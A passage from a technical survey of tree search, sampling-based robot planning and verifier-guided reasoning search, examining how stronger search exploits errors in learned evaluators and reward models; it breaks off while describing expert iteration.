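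Researchers have tested three ways to insert shallow minimax searches into a Monte Carlo search. The first uses minimax to choose the moves in each rollout. The second uses it to score the position where a rollout stops. The third runs a minimax search once a node has a certain number of visits and adds the result to the node's record as imaginary games. If a node has three visits and two wins, and minimax returns 0.6, the program might add 100 visits and 60 wins. The node's average then changes from 0.67 to 0.60, and it takes many real simulations with different results to move it far from there.

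Once Baier and Winands restricted the minimax searches to the most promising moves, the third method was the strongest of the three in Othello, Breakthrough and Catch the Lion, a small shogi variant. In Breakthrough it also beat a pure minimax program.

All their programs treat proven results separately. If the opponent has a winning reply to a move, the program marks the move as lost and stops averaging it. Taking the maximum or minimum of proven results is safe because those results contain no evaluator error.

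### Following the best line without averaging

*Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (Cohen-Solal, 2025) presents a variant of unbounded minimax. Unbounded minimax grows its tree selectively, as Monte Carlo tree search does, but it backs up minimax values instead of averages and always extends the line that currently looks best. The variant changes only the final decision, playing the move that the search selected most often even if another move has a higher value when the search ends.

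He compared algorithms on 22 board games with learned evaluators, playing about 2,700 matches per algorithm and game. With ten seconds per move, Monte Carlo tree search did significantly worse than unbounded minimax in every game, whether it used random rollouts or the learned evaluators. Among minimax methods that evaluate positions in batches, the new variant was best in 17 games, and a depth-limited search that considers only a few moves per position was best in the other five. With one second per move, the new variant was best in all 22.

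Unbounded minimax always follows the highest score, but it can correct an overrated leaf by extending it. The search replaces the leaf's score with the scores of the positions that follow, and if those are lower, it turns to another line. A mean backup would keep the original score in the average. Choosing the move that the search selected most often gives some protection against a leaf that the search has just reached and not yet checked.

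The comparison left out PUCT, the search AlphaZero uses, because the evaluators didn't provide the move probabilities it needs. Cohen-Solal had also trained the evaluators with Descent, his own minimax-based method, which may have favoured minimax. The results are strong evidence against plain averaging with these evaluators, but they don't show how minimax compares with PUCT.

Asai and Wissow argue on statistical grounds for backing up extremes in classical planning, where the task is to find any sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The evaluator estimates the remaining cost, so the best score is the lowest. If the leaves below an action have estimated costs of 3, 5, 4 and infinity (a dead end), the minimum is 3 but the average is infinite, even though the first three leaves may lead to the goal.

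Earlier planners that backed up the minimum still decided where to search next with formulas designed for averages. Asai and Wissow used extreme value theory instead. Under broad conditions, the amounts by which independent samples exceed a high threshold follow a generalized Pareto distribution, just as averages follow a normal distribution. They derived a new selection rule from a simple special case, the uniform distribution. With a limit of 10,000 nodes and a standard evaluator, the new search solved on average 67.8 more problems than a greedy search that always expands the lowest estimate, and 23.4 more than the previous version based on normal distributions. Methods designed to find the single most extreme sample solved over 300 fewer problems.

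The theory describes the distribution of the evaluator's estimates and doesn't show that the lowest one is correct. But when a planner of this kind overrates a leaf, it loses only search time, because it doesn't act until it has found a complete plan, and it can check exactly whether a plan reaches the goal.

### Which conditions favour which rule

We can compare noise, branching and visits directly in the earlier example. For the table, we again assume independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 per evaluation and equal visits to all children.

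| Children | Evaluations per child | Max: overestimation if all are worth 0 | Mean: underestimation if one is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| 81 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 81 | 16 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

More children make both rules worse. More evaluations per child or a less noisy evaluator would reduce the overestimation of the maximum but would not help the mean, which improves only if the search shifts its visits to the better child. Averaging therefore suits nodes with few visits, noisy evaluations and children of similar value, while the maximum suits well-explored nodes where one child is clearly better. Rules such as Mix and the softmax schedules apply this by moving gradually from averaging to the maximum.

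A single random game of Go is a noisy measure of a position, while a trained evaluator's score varies much less. This may explain why Coulom's maximum needed tens of thousands of simulations to overtake the mean, while Cohen-Solal's minimax search was ahead after one second. Neither averaging nor taking the maximum removes the errors that a trained evaluator's scores share.

A planner should average over random outcomes regardless of the number of visits, because it can choose its action but not the outcome. If an action gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing, it is worth 0.1, but the maximum over its observed outcomes will soon be 1. Power-UCT therefore averages over the outcomes of each action and applies the power mean only between actions.

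In deterministic problems, the best rule depends on how many sequences of moves fail. Li and Lim describe experiments with a method called MaxMCTS(λ), which averages at λ = 1 and takes the best child's value at λ = 0. The task was to cross a grid, and the more obstacles the grid contained, the lower λ had to be. When most paths are blocked, an average over all of them is a poor estimate of the value of the open one.

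## Robot planners and how exploitation is measured

A robot's actions are continuous, so a planner can't list them all in a tree. Instead, it samples whole action sequences and compares their scores. In a simulator, researchers can score the same sequences with both the learned evaluator and the true reward, which lets them measure how much of a failure comes from the evaluator.

### One cycle of sampling-based control

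*Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (Williams, Aldrich and Theodorou, 2015) introduced MPPI, which averages noisy copies of a plan with weights proportional to exp(score/λ). The controller executes the first action of the averaged plan, then uses the remaining actions as the starting plan for the next round.

Williams and colleagues ran this loop 50 times a second on a simulated race car and a simulated quadrotor. They wrote the cost functions themselves, so the scores had no learned part that a search could exploit. The race car's cost function, for example, penalised it for leaving the track and for deviating from 7 metres per second. According to *Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026), only the plan carries over between steps, and the spread of the noise resets to its preset value.

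The temperature λ sets the search strength. If three plans score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, their weights are:

| Temperature λ | Plan scoring 1.0 | Plan scoring 0.9 | Plan scoring 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | almost 0 |

*Finite sample guarantees of MPPI* (Lei, Nešić and Pu, 2026) shows that, with unlimited samples, these weights also minimize the expected cost plus λ times the KL divergence from the sampling distribution. A higher temperature λ therefore penalizes moving away from the proposals more strongly.

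Lei and colleagues also prove that a low temperature λ is right when the cost is exact. If one plan is clearly the best and the proposals cover its neighbourhood, the weighted average of unlimited samples approaches that plan as λ approaches zero. With M samples, their bound on the sampling error is proportional to exp(C²/2λ²)/√M, where C is the largest possible cost. Lowering λ from C to C/2 takes about 20 times as many samples to keep the same bound. With a learned evaluator, by the same argument, the average approaches the plan that the evaluator scores highest, regardless of how good that plan actually is.

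The controller executes an average of plans, which can be worse than any of them. If half of the good plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average hits the obstacle. Bakshi and Bose measured this effect and found it small, at most 0.05 standard deviations of the plans' true return in all but one task.

### Planning against learned preferences

Bakshi and Bose's preprint tests how much of the benefit of search remains when the evaluator is learned from preference labels. Besides HalfCheetah and Hopper, they used three Meta-World tasks, in which a simulated robot arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. The reference policy in each task, which they call the cloned policy, was a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour. At every step the planner took the cloned policy's next 20 actions, made 256 noisy versions of that sequence, and ran them in the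 true simulator.

The evaluator was a small network that learned from pairs of recorded segments, each with a label for the better one. The labels came from three sources:

- Crowd workers had compared 2,000 pairs for each of the two walking robots. They agreed with the true ranking on 73% of HalfCheetah pairs and 64% of Hopper pairs.
- For the arm tasks, a program produced up to 2,000 synthetic labels with random mistakes, agreeing with the true ranking on 86% to 88% of pairs.
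- Bakshi and Bose compared several hundred drawer and plate pairs themselves, without knowing the true returns. They called 13% to 18% of pairs ties and got about 97% of the others right.

As a control, the same planner ran with the true reward as its evaluator. The table gives true returns for gentle search (λ = 3) and hard search (λ = 0.01).

| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, perfect evaluator |
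|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

The evaluator trained on human labels gave the worst result. The drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs under hard search, although the cloned policy opened it in 10 out of 10. Hopper is a weaker case, because hard search also did badly there with the perfect evaluator, and the gap between 356 and 396 could be due to chance.

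Part of the loss comes from noise in the proposals. On HalfCheetah, averaging all 256 noisy plans with equal weights scored 233, far below the cloned policy's 412. Gentle search more than made up for this drop, but hard search lost almost all of what gentle search had gained.

More labels helped on the drawer task but not on the plate task. With 2,000 synthetic labels, going from gentle to hard search raised the drawer return from 899 to 948 but lowered the plate return from 977 to 319. On the window task, search helped with any number of labels, raising the return from 295 to between 375 and 392. Noise lowered the true return there by only about a third of a standard deviation, compared with 0.7 to 2.2 in the other tasks, and selection raised it by more than that.

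Bakshi and Bose also tested best-of-n over single actions, with noisy copies of the cloned policy's action as candidates. One noisy action scored 755 on the drawer and 878 on the plate. With an evaluator trained on 500 pairs, choosing the best of 16 lowered these scores to 530 and 375. With 2,000 pairs, selection beat a single noisy action for every n they tried.

Two further checks make it less likely that the effect depends on the simulator or on the form of the evaluator's input. When the planner used a learned model of the dynamics, hard search still improved performance with the perfect evaluator and reduced it with the learned one, from 377 to 255 on HalfCheetah. With an evaluator that scored camera images, the planner opened the drawer in one of 10 hard-search runs.

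All of these results come from simulations with small networks. Most averages cover 10 runs (five evaluators, each with two starting positions), and the human labels for the robot arm come from two people. The standard errors are sometimes large (504 ± 74 for the drawer with synthetic labels), but the fall from 851 to 216 with human labels is much larger than the standard errors.

### Where harder search starts to hurt

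For a fixed set of proposals, there is an exact condition for when harder search helps. Let J be a plan's true return, Ĵ its score, and η = 1/λ the search strength. If the planner weights plans by exp(ηĴ), the weighted average of J changes with η at the rate

d E[J] / dη = Cov(J, Ĵ)

where the covariance uses the planner's current weights. Harder search therefore improves the selected plans as long as score and true return are positively correlated among the plans that carry the weight. At high η only the top-scored plans count, so an evaluator can rank the proposals well overall and still mislead a hard search.

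When the search is gentle, the gain is approximately

√2 · ρ · σ_J · d

where ρ is the correlation between score and true return across all the proposals, σ_J is the standard deviation of their true returns, and d is √KL, the distance that Gao and colleagues used for language models. Bakshi and Bose fitted the same kind of curve, a·d − b·d², to each task, and it explained 79% to 99% of the variation. Putting all the weight on one of 256 plans gives d = 2.35. The two walkers did best near d = 1.2 and d = 1.0, which corresponds to spreading the weight evenly over about 60 and 94 plans. With 500 labels, the drawer and plate tasks lost from the start, and the window task gained throughout.

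### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

The evaluator trained on 500 synthetic drawer labels predicted held-out labels with an accuracy of 0.88. The labels match the truth only 86% to 88% of the time, so even a perfect evaluator could hardly have scored higher. Yet across the planner's own proposals, the correlation ρ between the evaluator's scores and the true returns was 0.07. If the values are normally distributed, the evaluator ordered only about 52% of pairs correctly. By contrast, the Hopper evaluator's correlation with the true reward was only 0.08 per step on the labelled data but 0.66 on the proposals.

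One likely reason is that the labelled segments differ much more in quality than the proposals do. The drawer segments came from runs whose noise ranged from none to heavy, while the proposals are all variations on one plan from one state. Suppose an evaluator makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. If true returns have a standard deviation of 5, it ranks 94% of pairs correctly. If they have a standard deviation of 0.2, the same evaluator ranks only 56% correctly.

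The human drawer labels support this explanation. The evaluator trained on them had the highest held-out accuracy, 0.97, but was the worst to plan with. Of the 300 pairs, 55 were ties, in which the labeller saw no difference. When Bakshi and Bose relabelled all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well when they dropped 55 of the relabelled pairs at random, but it never opened the drawer when they dropped the 55 ties instead. Planning depended on the order of these close pairs, which the labeller couldn't supply.

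The planner also reaches states that the labels never covered. A large error on a rare state barely affects held-out accuracy, just as the rare worthless answers in the best-of-n example barely affected the average error. Huang and colleagues use a similar construction to prove their lower bound for best-of-n.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the loss from optimizing a learned reward in terms of the reward's error on the labelled distribution and a coverage factor. This factor can be arbitrarily large if the optimized policy favours outputs that are rare in the labelled distribution. The title of a 2024 paper by Fluri and colleagues states the conclusion: *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable value.

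Studies of language models have found the same problem with judging a reward model by its accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmark accuracy may mislead when the benchmark's answers differ from those of the model being trained. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), which cites Fluri and colleagues, found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it.

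Bakshi and Bose conclude that developers should test an evaluator on the planner's own proposals. Someone ranks 100 pairs of proposals by true return, and the share c that the evaluator orders the same way gives an estimate of the correlation:

ρ = sin(π(c − ½))

They also use the estimate to set the temperature. This safeguard is empirical and can fail at states where the estimate is too high. With 100 pairs, c has a standard error of about five percentage points, so an estimated correlation near zero is uncertain by about 0.16. In 11 of 13 experimental settings, correlations computed from all 256 proposals predicted the initial slope of the curve to within 6%.

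In deployment a person has to do the ranking, which is harder. Two people who tried it judged about 70% of the pairs to be ties. The remaining pairs are the easy ones, so the evaluator looks better than it is unless the formula corrects for ties. The test also can't detect a mistake that the person shares with the evaluator, which is a danger if the same person supplied the training labels.

Good results on the cloned policy's states don't guarantee good results elsewhere either. In every task except HalfCheetah where search did harm, the evaluators ranked proposals less accurately at the states that hard search visited. Labels from those states helped a great deal. When Bakshi and Bose took half of the 500 drawer labels from the planner's own episodes, the hard-search return rose from 504 to 834.

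### Two patterns in the executed episodes

A developer could also track the evaluator's score for the episodes the robot executes. Bakshi and Bose found that, on the drawer task with synthetic labels, this score was much higher under hard search than under gentle search, while the true return was lower. In one recorded episode, the arm lifted its hand into a corner that the evaluator rated highly but that never appeared in the training data. They interpret this pattern as extremal Goodhart.

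On the plate task, and with human labels, the score of the executed episode fell along with the true return. At each step, the planner picked a high-scoring plan but carried out only its first action. At the next state that plan scored lower, and the planner picked another with an inflated score. In a recorded drawer episode with human labels, the arm kept pulling about 10 centimetres short of the handle. Bakshi and Bose interpret this pattern as the optimizer's curse, repeated at every step. A developer watching the score would notice this problem, but would see apparent progress in the first pattern.

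Both interpretations are tentative. On the plate task, the selected plans were truly better than the average proposal over their 20-step horizon, and the loss came from what happened afterward. The horizon can't be the whole explanation, though, because the perfect evaluator did well with the same 20 steps. On the drawer task, selection itself lowered the plans' true return. The total drop over an episode was 151 with synthetic labels and 373 with human labels, whereas selection with the perfect evaluator raised the return by 632.

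### Telling a scoring failure from a search failure

Bakshi and Bose could attribute the failures to the evaluator because they planned on the true simulator and had a perfect evaluator for comparison. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a test for planners that rely on a learned model. The test needs tasks with a known solution, so they take a short stretch of a demonstration and make its last frame the goal, which the demonstrated actions are certain to reach.

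The planners in their study use the cross-entropy method, which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 10 with the lowest cost, samples 300 more around those, and repeats this for 15 or 30 rounds. The cost is the same kind of learned distance to a goal image that Zhang and Li's planner used. After a failure, Jia and colleagues compute the planner's cost for the known solution. If that cost is lower than the cost of every candidate they compare it with, they call this a search failure, because the planner would have ranked the solution above those candidates if it had sampled it. Otherwise they call it a scoring failure.

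Chang and colleagues describe a chain of states that is a pure search failure by this test, because the exact value function prefers the one correct sequence. With A actions, n steps and m random sequences, the chance of sampling the correct one is 1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ. More search would help here, but it is impractical because even with ten actions and ten steps, a 63% chance takes ten billion samples.

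Jia and colleagues found both kinds of failure in four simulated environments:

| Environment | Search failures, first model | Search failures, second model |
|---|---|---|
| PushT (pushing a block into place) | 29 of 34 | 23 of 28 |
| Wall (reaching a goal through a door) | 19 of 25 | not tested |
| Meta-World | 0 of 67 | 0 of 85 |
| RoboCasa (a simulated kitchen) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 10 |

They checked the labels on a separate set of PushT tasks by executing 900 candidates per task. Only three of the 20 failures had a successful candidate among the 900, and those were the three that the test had labeled scoring failures.

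To find out whether the model's predictions or the evaluator caused the scoring failures, Jia and colleagues recomputed the cost from the plans' real outcomes, as Zhang and Li did. With the real outcomes, a successful plan on Meta-World had a lower cost than a failed one 94% of the time, compared with 54% with the predicted outcomes. The distance was therefore a sound evaluator, and the model's predictions caused the failures. In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, the evaluator failed even when the predictions were exact.

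Jia and colleagues also derive when each kind of failure should occur. They assume a fixed set of N candidates whose prediction errors average zero, have light tails of scale σ, and are independent of the real costs. The real cost of the chosen plan then exceeds the lowest real cost by at most 2σ√(2 log N) on average. If σ is small, a bad choice means the search had no good candidates. If σ is large, the chosen plan is mostly the one whose cost was most underestimated. Jia and colleagues treat these results as predictions to test, because the cross-entropy method breaks the fixed-set assumption by sampling later candidates around those that scored best in earlier rounds.

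One prediction was that a larger search would lower the real cost mainly where search causes the failures. With four times as many samples per round, successes on PushT rose from 62 to 70 out of 96 with the first model and from 68 to 70 with the second. On Meta-World with the first model, the larger search found a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. With the second model, successes rose from 27 to 34, which could be due to chance.

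The kind of failure depends on the model as well as the task. Jia and colleagues stored the first PushT model's numbers at lower precision, which made its predictions worse, and changed nothing else. The share of failures that were scoring failures rose from 22% to 80% at 6 bits and 91% at 4 bits. Doubling the distance to the goal also raised this share, from 3 of 20 failures to 13 of 25.

Labeling a case a search failure doesn't guarantee that a larger search would succeed, and labeling it a scoring failure doesn't rule out that the search also missed good plans. The test also requires a known solution.

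When a model's scores are unreliable, a planner may do better by averaging candidate plans than by choosing among them. For each of 168 new Meta-World tasks, Jia and colleagues retrieved the 30 demonstration segments that best matched the task. At least one of the 30 worked in 95% of tasks, but the one with the best predicted score worked in only about half, little better than a random pick. Executing the average of all 30, without using the model, solved 127 of the 168 tasks, compared with at most 87 when the planner used the model to choose. Averaging depends on the demonstrations being similar. On Wall, where they pass through the door at different times, it solved 3 of 64 tasks.

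## Searching over reasoning steps with a learned verifier

With best-of-n, a language model that makes a mistake in its first line still writes out the rest of the solution. If a verifier can score a solution while the model is still writing it, the program can drop bad starts early and use the computation on better ones. But this search selects many times with the same flawed verifier, and it can't bring back a good start it has dropped.

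### Scoring an unfinished solution

*Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) distinguishes outcome reward models, which give a complete solution one score, from process reward models (PRMs), which score each intermediate step. Some PRMs predict whether the latest step is correct. Others estimate the chance that a solution continued from that step will reach the right answer, which makes them value functions for text. The two kinds of PRM can score the same step differently, because a step can be correct without making the right answer more likely.

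The verifier's training labels come from people, another language model acting as judge, or rollouts. In a rollout, the model completes a partial solution, and a program checks the final answer. If six of eight completions are right, the partial solution's label is 0.75.

That label is an average over the reference policy's completions, but the purpose of the search is to find the best completion. When answers vary in quality instead of being just right or wrong, a partial solution that usually leads to a fair answer may outrank one that occasionally leads to an excellent answer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a case in which beam search does badly even though its value function has no estimation error.

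### Beam search and lookahead search

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, describe beam search over reasoning steps as follows:

1. The language model writes N candidates for the first step.
2. The PRM scores each candidate.
3. The program keeps the N/M candidates with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. The model writes M continuations of each survivor, which gives N candidates again, and the program returns to the scoring step.

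With N = 16 and M = 4, the search keeps four candidates after each round. It stops when the solutions are finished or after 40 rounds. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) still starts from this procedure.

Lookahead search changes only the scoring. The model continues each candidate for up to k more steps, without random sampling. The PRM scores the end of that continuation, and the search uses that score for the original candidate. If the PRM is accurate, this should improve the estimates, but each round takes k + 1 times as much computation.

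### How one mistake can fill the beam

Suppose 15 of the 16 first steps are sound and score between 0.6 and 0.8. The other step scores 0.9 because the PRM fails to detect a mistake in it. The program keeps that step and three sound ones, and the model writes four continuations of each. If the PRM still misses the mistake, all four continuations of the flawed step score 0.9 and take all four places. Every later candidate then contains the mistake, so even if the PRM later detects it and lowers the scores to 0.1, no sound solution is left.

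Best-of-16 with the same first steps would score only the finished solutions. The flawed solution would then score 0.1, and the program would return one of the others.

A wrong step that the verifier overrates can take over the beam because its continuations inherit the error. If errors were independent, wide beams would be fairly safe. Suppose the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and a correct partial solution's true value is 1 higher than a wrong one's. A single correct candidate among 16 then ranks outside the top four 39% of the time, but four correct candidates among 64 all rank outside the top 16 only about 2% of the time. In practice, continuations of the same start share much of their text, and probably much of the verifier's error too.

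*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) derives a lower bound on the chance that no correct candidate survives a round. The bound is the chance that all the correct candidates score below a cutoff, multiplied by the chance that enough wrong ones score above it to fill the beam. For one correct candidate among 16, the bound is about 23%, and the actual chance is 39%. Even a 2% chance per round of discarding every correct candidate adds up to an 18% chance over ten rounds and 55% over 40.

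Crowding out can also happen without a learned verifier. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies beam search that ranks partial answers by the language model's own estimated probabilities. In one constructed case, the model writes the correct next token 2% of the time. With up to 156 samples at each point, the search still loses the correct answer at least half the time, because rare wrong tokens take its place. The construction needs a vocabulary of far more than six million tokens, much larger than any real model's, so real searches may need far fewer samples.

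### Easy and hard questions

Snell and colleagues tested these methods in 2024 with PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They first tried a PRM trained on human labels for solutions by GPT-4. Even best-of-n exploited it easily, probably because PaLM 2's solutions differ from GPT-4's. They then trained a PRM on PaLM 2's own rollouts and used it for the rest of the experiments. Each method finished with a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

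Beam search was clearly better than best-of-n at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew to 256 generations, and it often fell behind. The researchers sorted the questions into five equal groups by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget rose from 4 to 256, while best-of-n did not. On the next two groups, beam search was consistently better. Neither method made much progress on the hardest group.

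Some of the solutions the search selected ended in repetitive steps with little content, or consisted of only one or two steps. Snell and colleagues take this as a sign that the search exploited the PRM. They argue that the PRM is already mostly right on easy questions, so stronger search mainly amplifies the effect of spurious features on its scores. On harder questions, the language model rarely finds a correct start by itself, so the PRM's guidance helps more.

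Lookahead search generally did worst at any given budget. Snell and colleagues attribute this partly to the extra computation it needs and partly to stronger exploitation of the verifier. Their comparison can't separate the two, because with three steps of lookahead, a budget of 256 allows only 64 beams.

### When keeping everything works better

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, which writes complete solutions and keeps them all. They guided the beam search with either a value model or a PRM that judges single steps. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one returned solution is correct. The table gives the coverage of beam search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for the 7-billion-parameter model DeepSeekMath.

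| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search kept only one in eight candidates at each step, so it generated about eight times as much text as repeated sampling, but it did worse at 32 solutions. On GSM8K, the easier school problems from Cobbe and colleagues, PRM-guided search started more than 20 points ahead, but it was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about five points at 32.

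Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is correct, which is the right measure for a program that can check every answer. But a chatbot has to choose one answer, and Yu and colleagues didn't test how well it would choose.

To find the cause, they completed each partial solution several times and counted it as valid if any completion was correct. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with the value model, the program had discarded every valid partial solution at some step. This share may be somewhat too high, because a flawed partial solution counts as valid if even one completion happens to be correct.

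The clearest evidence of harmful selection comes from searches that always kept eight candidates. When the model wrote more candidates per step, coverage didn't improve and sometimes fell. Yu and colleagues also looked at the first selection alone, with up to 256 candidates. With more candidates, more problems had at least one valid start among them, but the verifier's selections improved only slightly, levelled off or got worse.

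### Whether better verifiers allow more search

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, extend the overestimation argument from the Atari study to beam search. They assume one correct candidate, worth Δ more than the n − 1 wrong ones, and independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. The best wrong score is then too high by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)), which reaches Δ when n equals

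n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

The maximum useful number of candidates, n̂, grows quickly with the verifier's accuracy, from about 3 when Δ/σ is 1 to 8 when it is 2 and 91 when it is 3.

However, search doesn't necessarily start to hurt at n̂. When Δ/σ = 2.33, n̂ is 16, and the correct candidate still gets the top score about 70% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. Under these assumptions, choosing by score is never worse than choosing at random, for any n. If search does worse than a single sample, the verifier's errors must violate these assumptions, for example by systematically favouring certain wrong steps.

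In their experiments, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 5,975 questions in ten subjects. When a PRM scored the steps, going from a single sample to a beam of four, with four continuations of each partial answer kept, raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points. When perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to the model, replaced the PRM, one model's accuracy stayed level and the other two lost 5.4 and 3.9 points. These drops are uncertain, with standard errors of about three points at a beam of four. They tested no wider beam, so they never reached a point where the PRM stopped helping.

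Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a value model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2.5 million solutions by DeepSeek models. It guided three generators on four sets of competition problems:

| Generator | Budget | Majority vote | Value-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| 7 billion | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% |
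| 14 billion | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% |

Accuracy kept rising with the budget for all three. With the smallest generator, two older 7-billion-parameter PRMs reached only 40.2% and 41.6%, barely better than voting without a verifier. The advantage was smallest for the largest generator, perhaps because its solutions differ most from the 1.5-billion-parameter model's completions, which were used to produce the labels. However, the largest generator also had a smaller budget.

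This search applied weak selection pressure. It compared blocks of 4,096 tokens, so a typical solution of about 11,000 tokens went through only about three selections, each keeping half the candidates. Shorter blocks, which mean more selections, lowered accuracy. The search also ended with a weighted vote. When it returned the top-scored solution instead, searching brought no such benefit.

Training a verifier for the task seems to matter more than making it large. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) tested PRMs on language-model agents that analyse data. As the beam-search budget grew, accuracy with a 72-billion-parameter PRM for mathematics went from 33.6% to 30.9% and then 32.4%. A 4-billion-parameter PRM trained on data analysis gave higher accuracy at every budget. *AgentPRM* (2025) uses the same kind of beam search to choose an agent's actions, but its worked example is a single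 success and gives no evidence about larger budgets.

Better training helps within mathematics as well. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) kept four partial solutions per round and varied the number of continuations. With 12 continuations each, a verifier trained on both step labels and final answers beat one trained on final answers alone by 4.9 points. But *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that tree search was no more accurate than best-of-n, even though it used more compute, and that the PRM became less reliable later in a solution.

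Some newer verifiers, called generative verifiers, write out their reasoning before they judge an answer. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), longer reasoning raised the open model gpt-oss-120B's score for judging individual proof steps from 61 to 75 out of 100, while sampling several short judgements did not help substantially. That experiment tested judgement without search. In *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026), tree search with a generative PRM relied more on filtering out clearly poor partial solutions than on ranking the promising ones.

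Better verifiers have therefore probably moved the point at which more search stops helping, at least on tasks like those they were trained on. These experiments don't show how far, because neither Dalal and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues searched hard enough with their best verifier to reach that point. On unfamiliar tasks, more search can still do harm at modest search budgets, even with a large verifier.

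### Tests and proof checkers

Some verifiers accept or reject an answer instead of scoring it. A language model can write programs until one passes a set of tests, for example. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that accuracy then has a ceiling. If each attempt is correct with probability p, and wrong but able to pass with probability f, the first program to pass is correct with probability

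p / (p + f)

With p = 10% and f = 5%, that is 67%. The figure doesn't change with the number of attempts at a task, because the program stops at the first pass instead of looking for an extreme score.

Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests of HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to judge whether programs were correct. Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when a weaker model had written them. For many weaker models, even unlimited attempts couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program converted them all to integers, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers.

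More attempts also change which tasks get an answer. Suppose half the tasks are easy (p = 80%, f = 2%) and half are hard (p = 1%, f = 5%). After one attempt per task, 8% of the passing programs are wrong. If the model keeps generating programs until every task has one that passes, 43% are wrong, because most of the additional passing programs are for hard tasks. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

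A proof assistant checks every step of a formal proof, so it has f = 0 for the statement it receives. If it accepts a proof, the statement follows from the assumptions, so a search has no estimation error to exploit. Tests that cover every possible input give the same guarantee for a program. In both cases, more attempts have no downside except the extra computation.

But the statement itself may be wrong. If someone formalizes a theorem and accidentally includes two contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows, so the proof assistant will accept a short proof that has nothing to do with the intended theorem. Similarly, if the tests for a sorting program check only that the output is in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The formula p/(p + f) applies again, with f now the chance of an answer that satisfies the wrong specification. Shortcuts are often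 easier to find than real solutions, so f may be much larger than p. A person can at least look for such a mistake before the search begins by reading a single specification, whereas a learned verifier's errors may lie in answers that no one has seen yet.

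## Training the evaluator on the results of search

Game programs retrain their evaluator on the results of search, whereas a verifier for reasoning steps usually stays fixed while the search runs. Retraining can therefore put the search's mistakes into the training data. The value target, which is the number the program treats as the correct score for each position, mainly determines whether the next evaluator corrects a mistake or learns it.

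### One round of the loop

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called their version of the loop expert iteration. The expert is a slow tree search, and the apprentice is a fast neural network that learns to imitate it. One round has five steps:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, and the program picks positions from them.
2. The expert searches each position, with the apprentice's network guiding it towards promising moves.
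3. The program records each position together with the expert's choice of move.
4. A new apprentice trains on these records until it reproduces the choices without searching, which is called distillation.
5. The new apprentice guides the expert in the next round.

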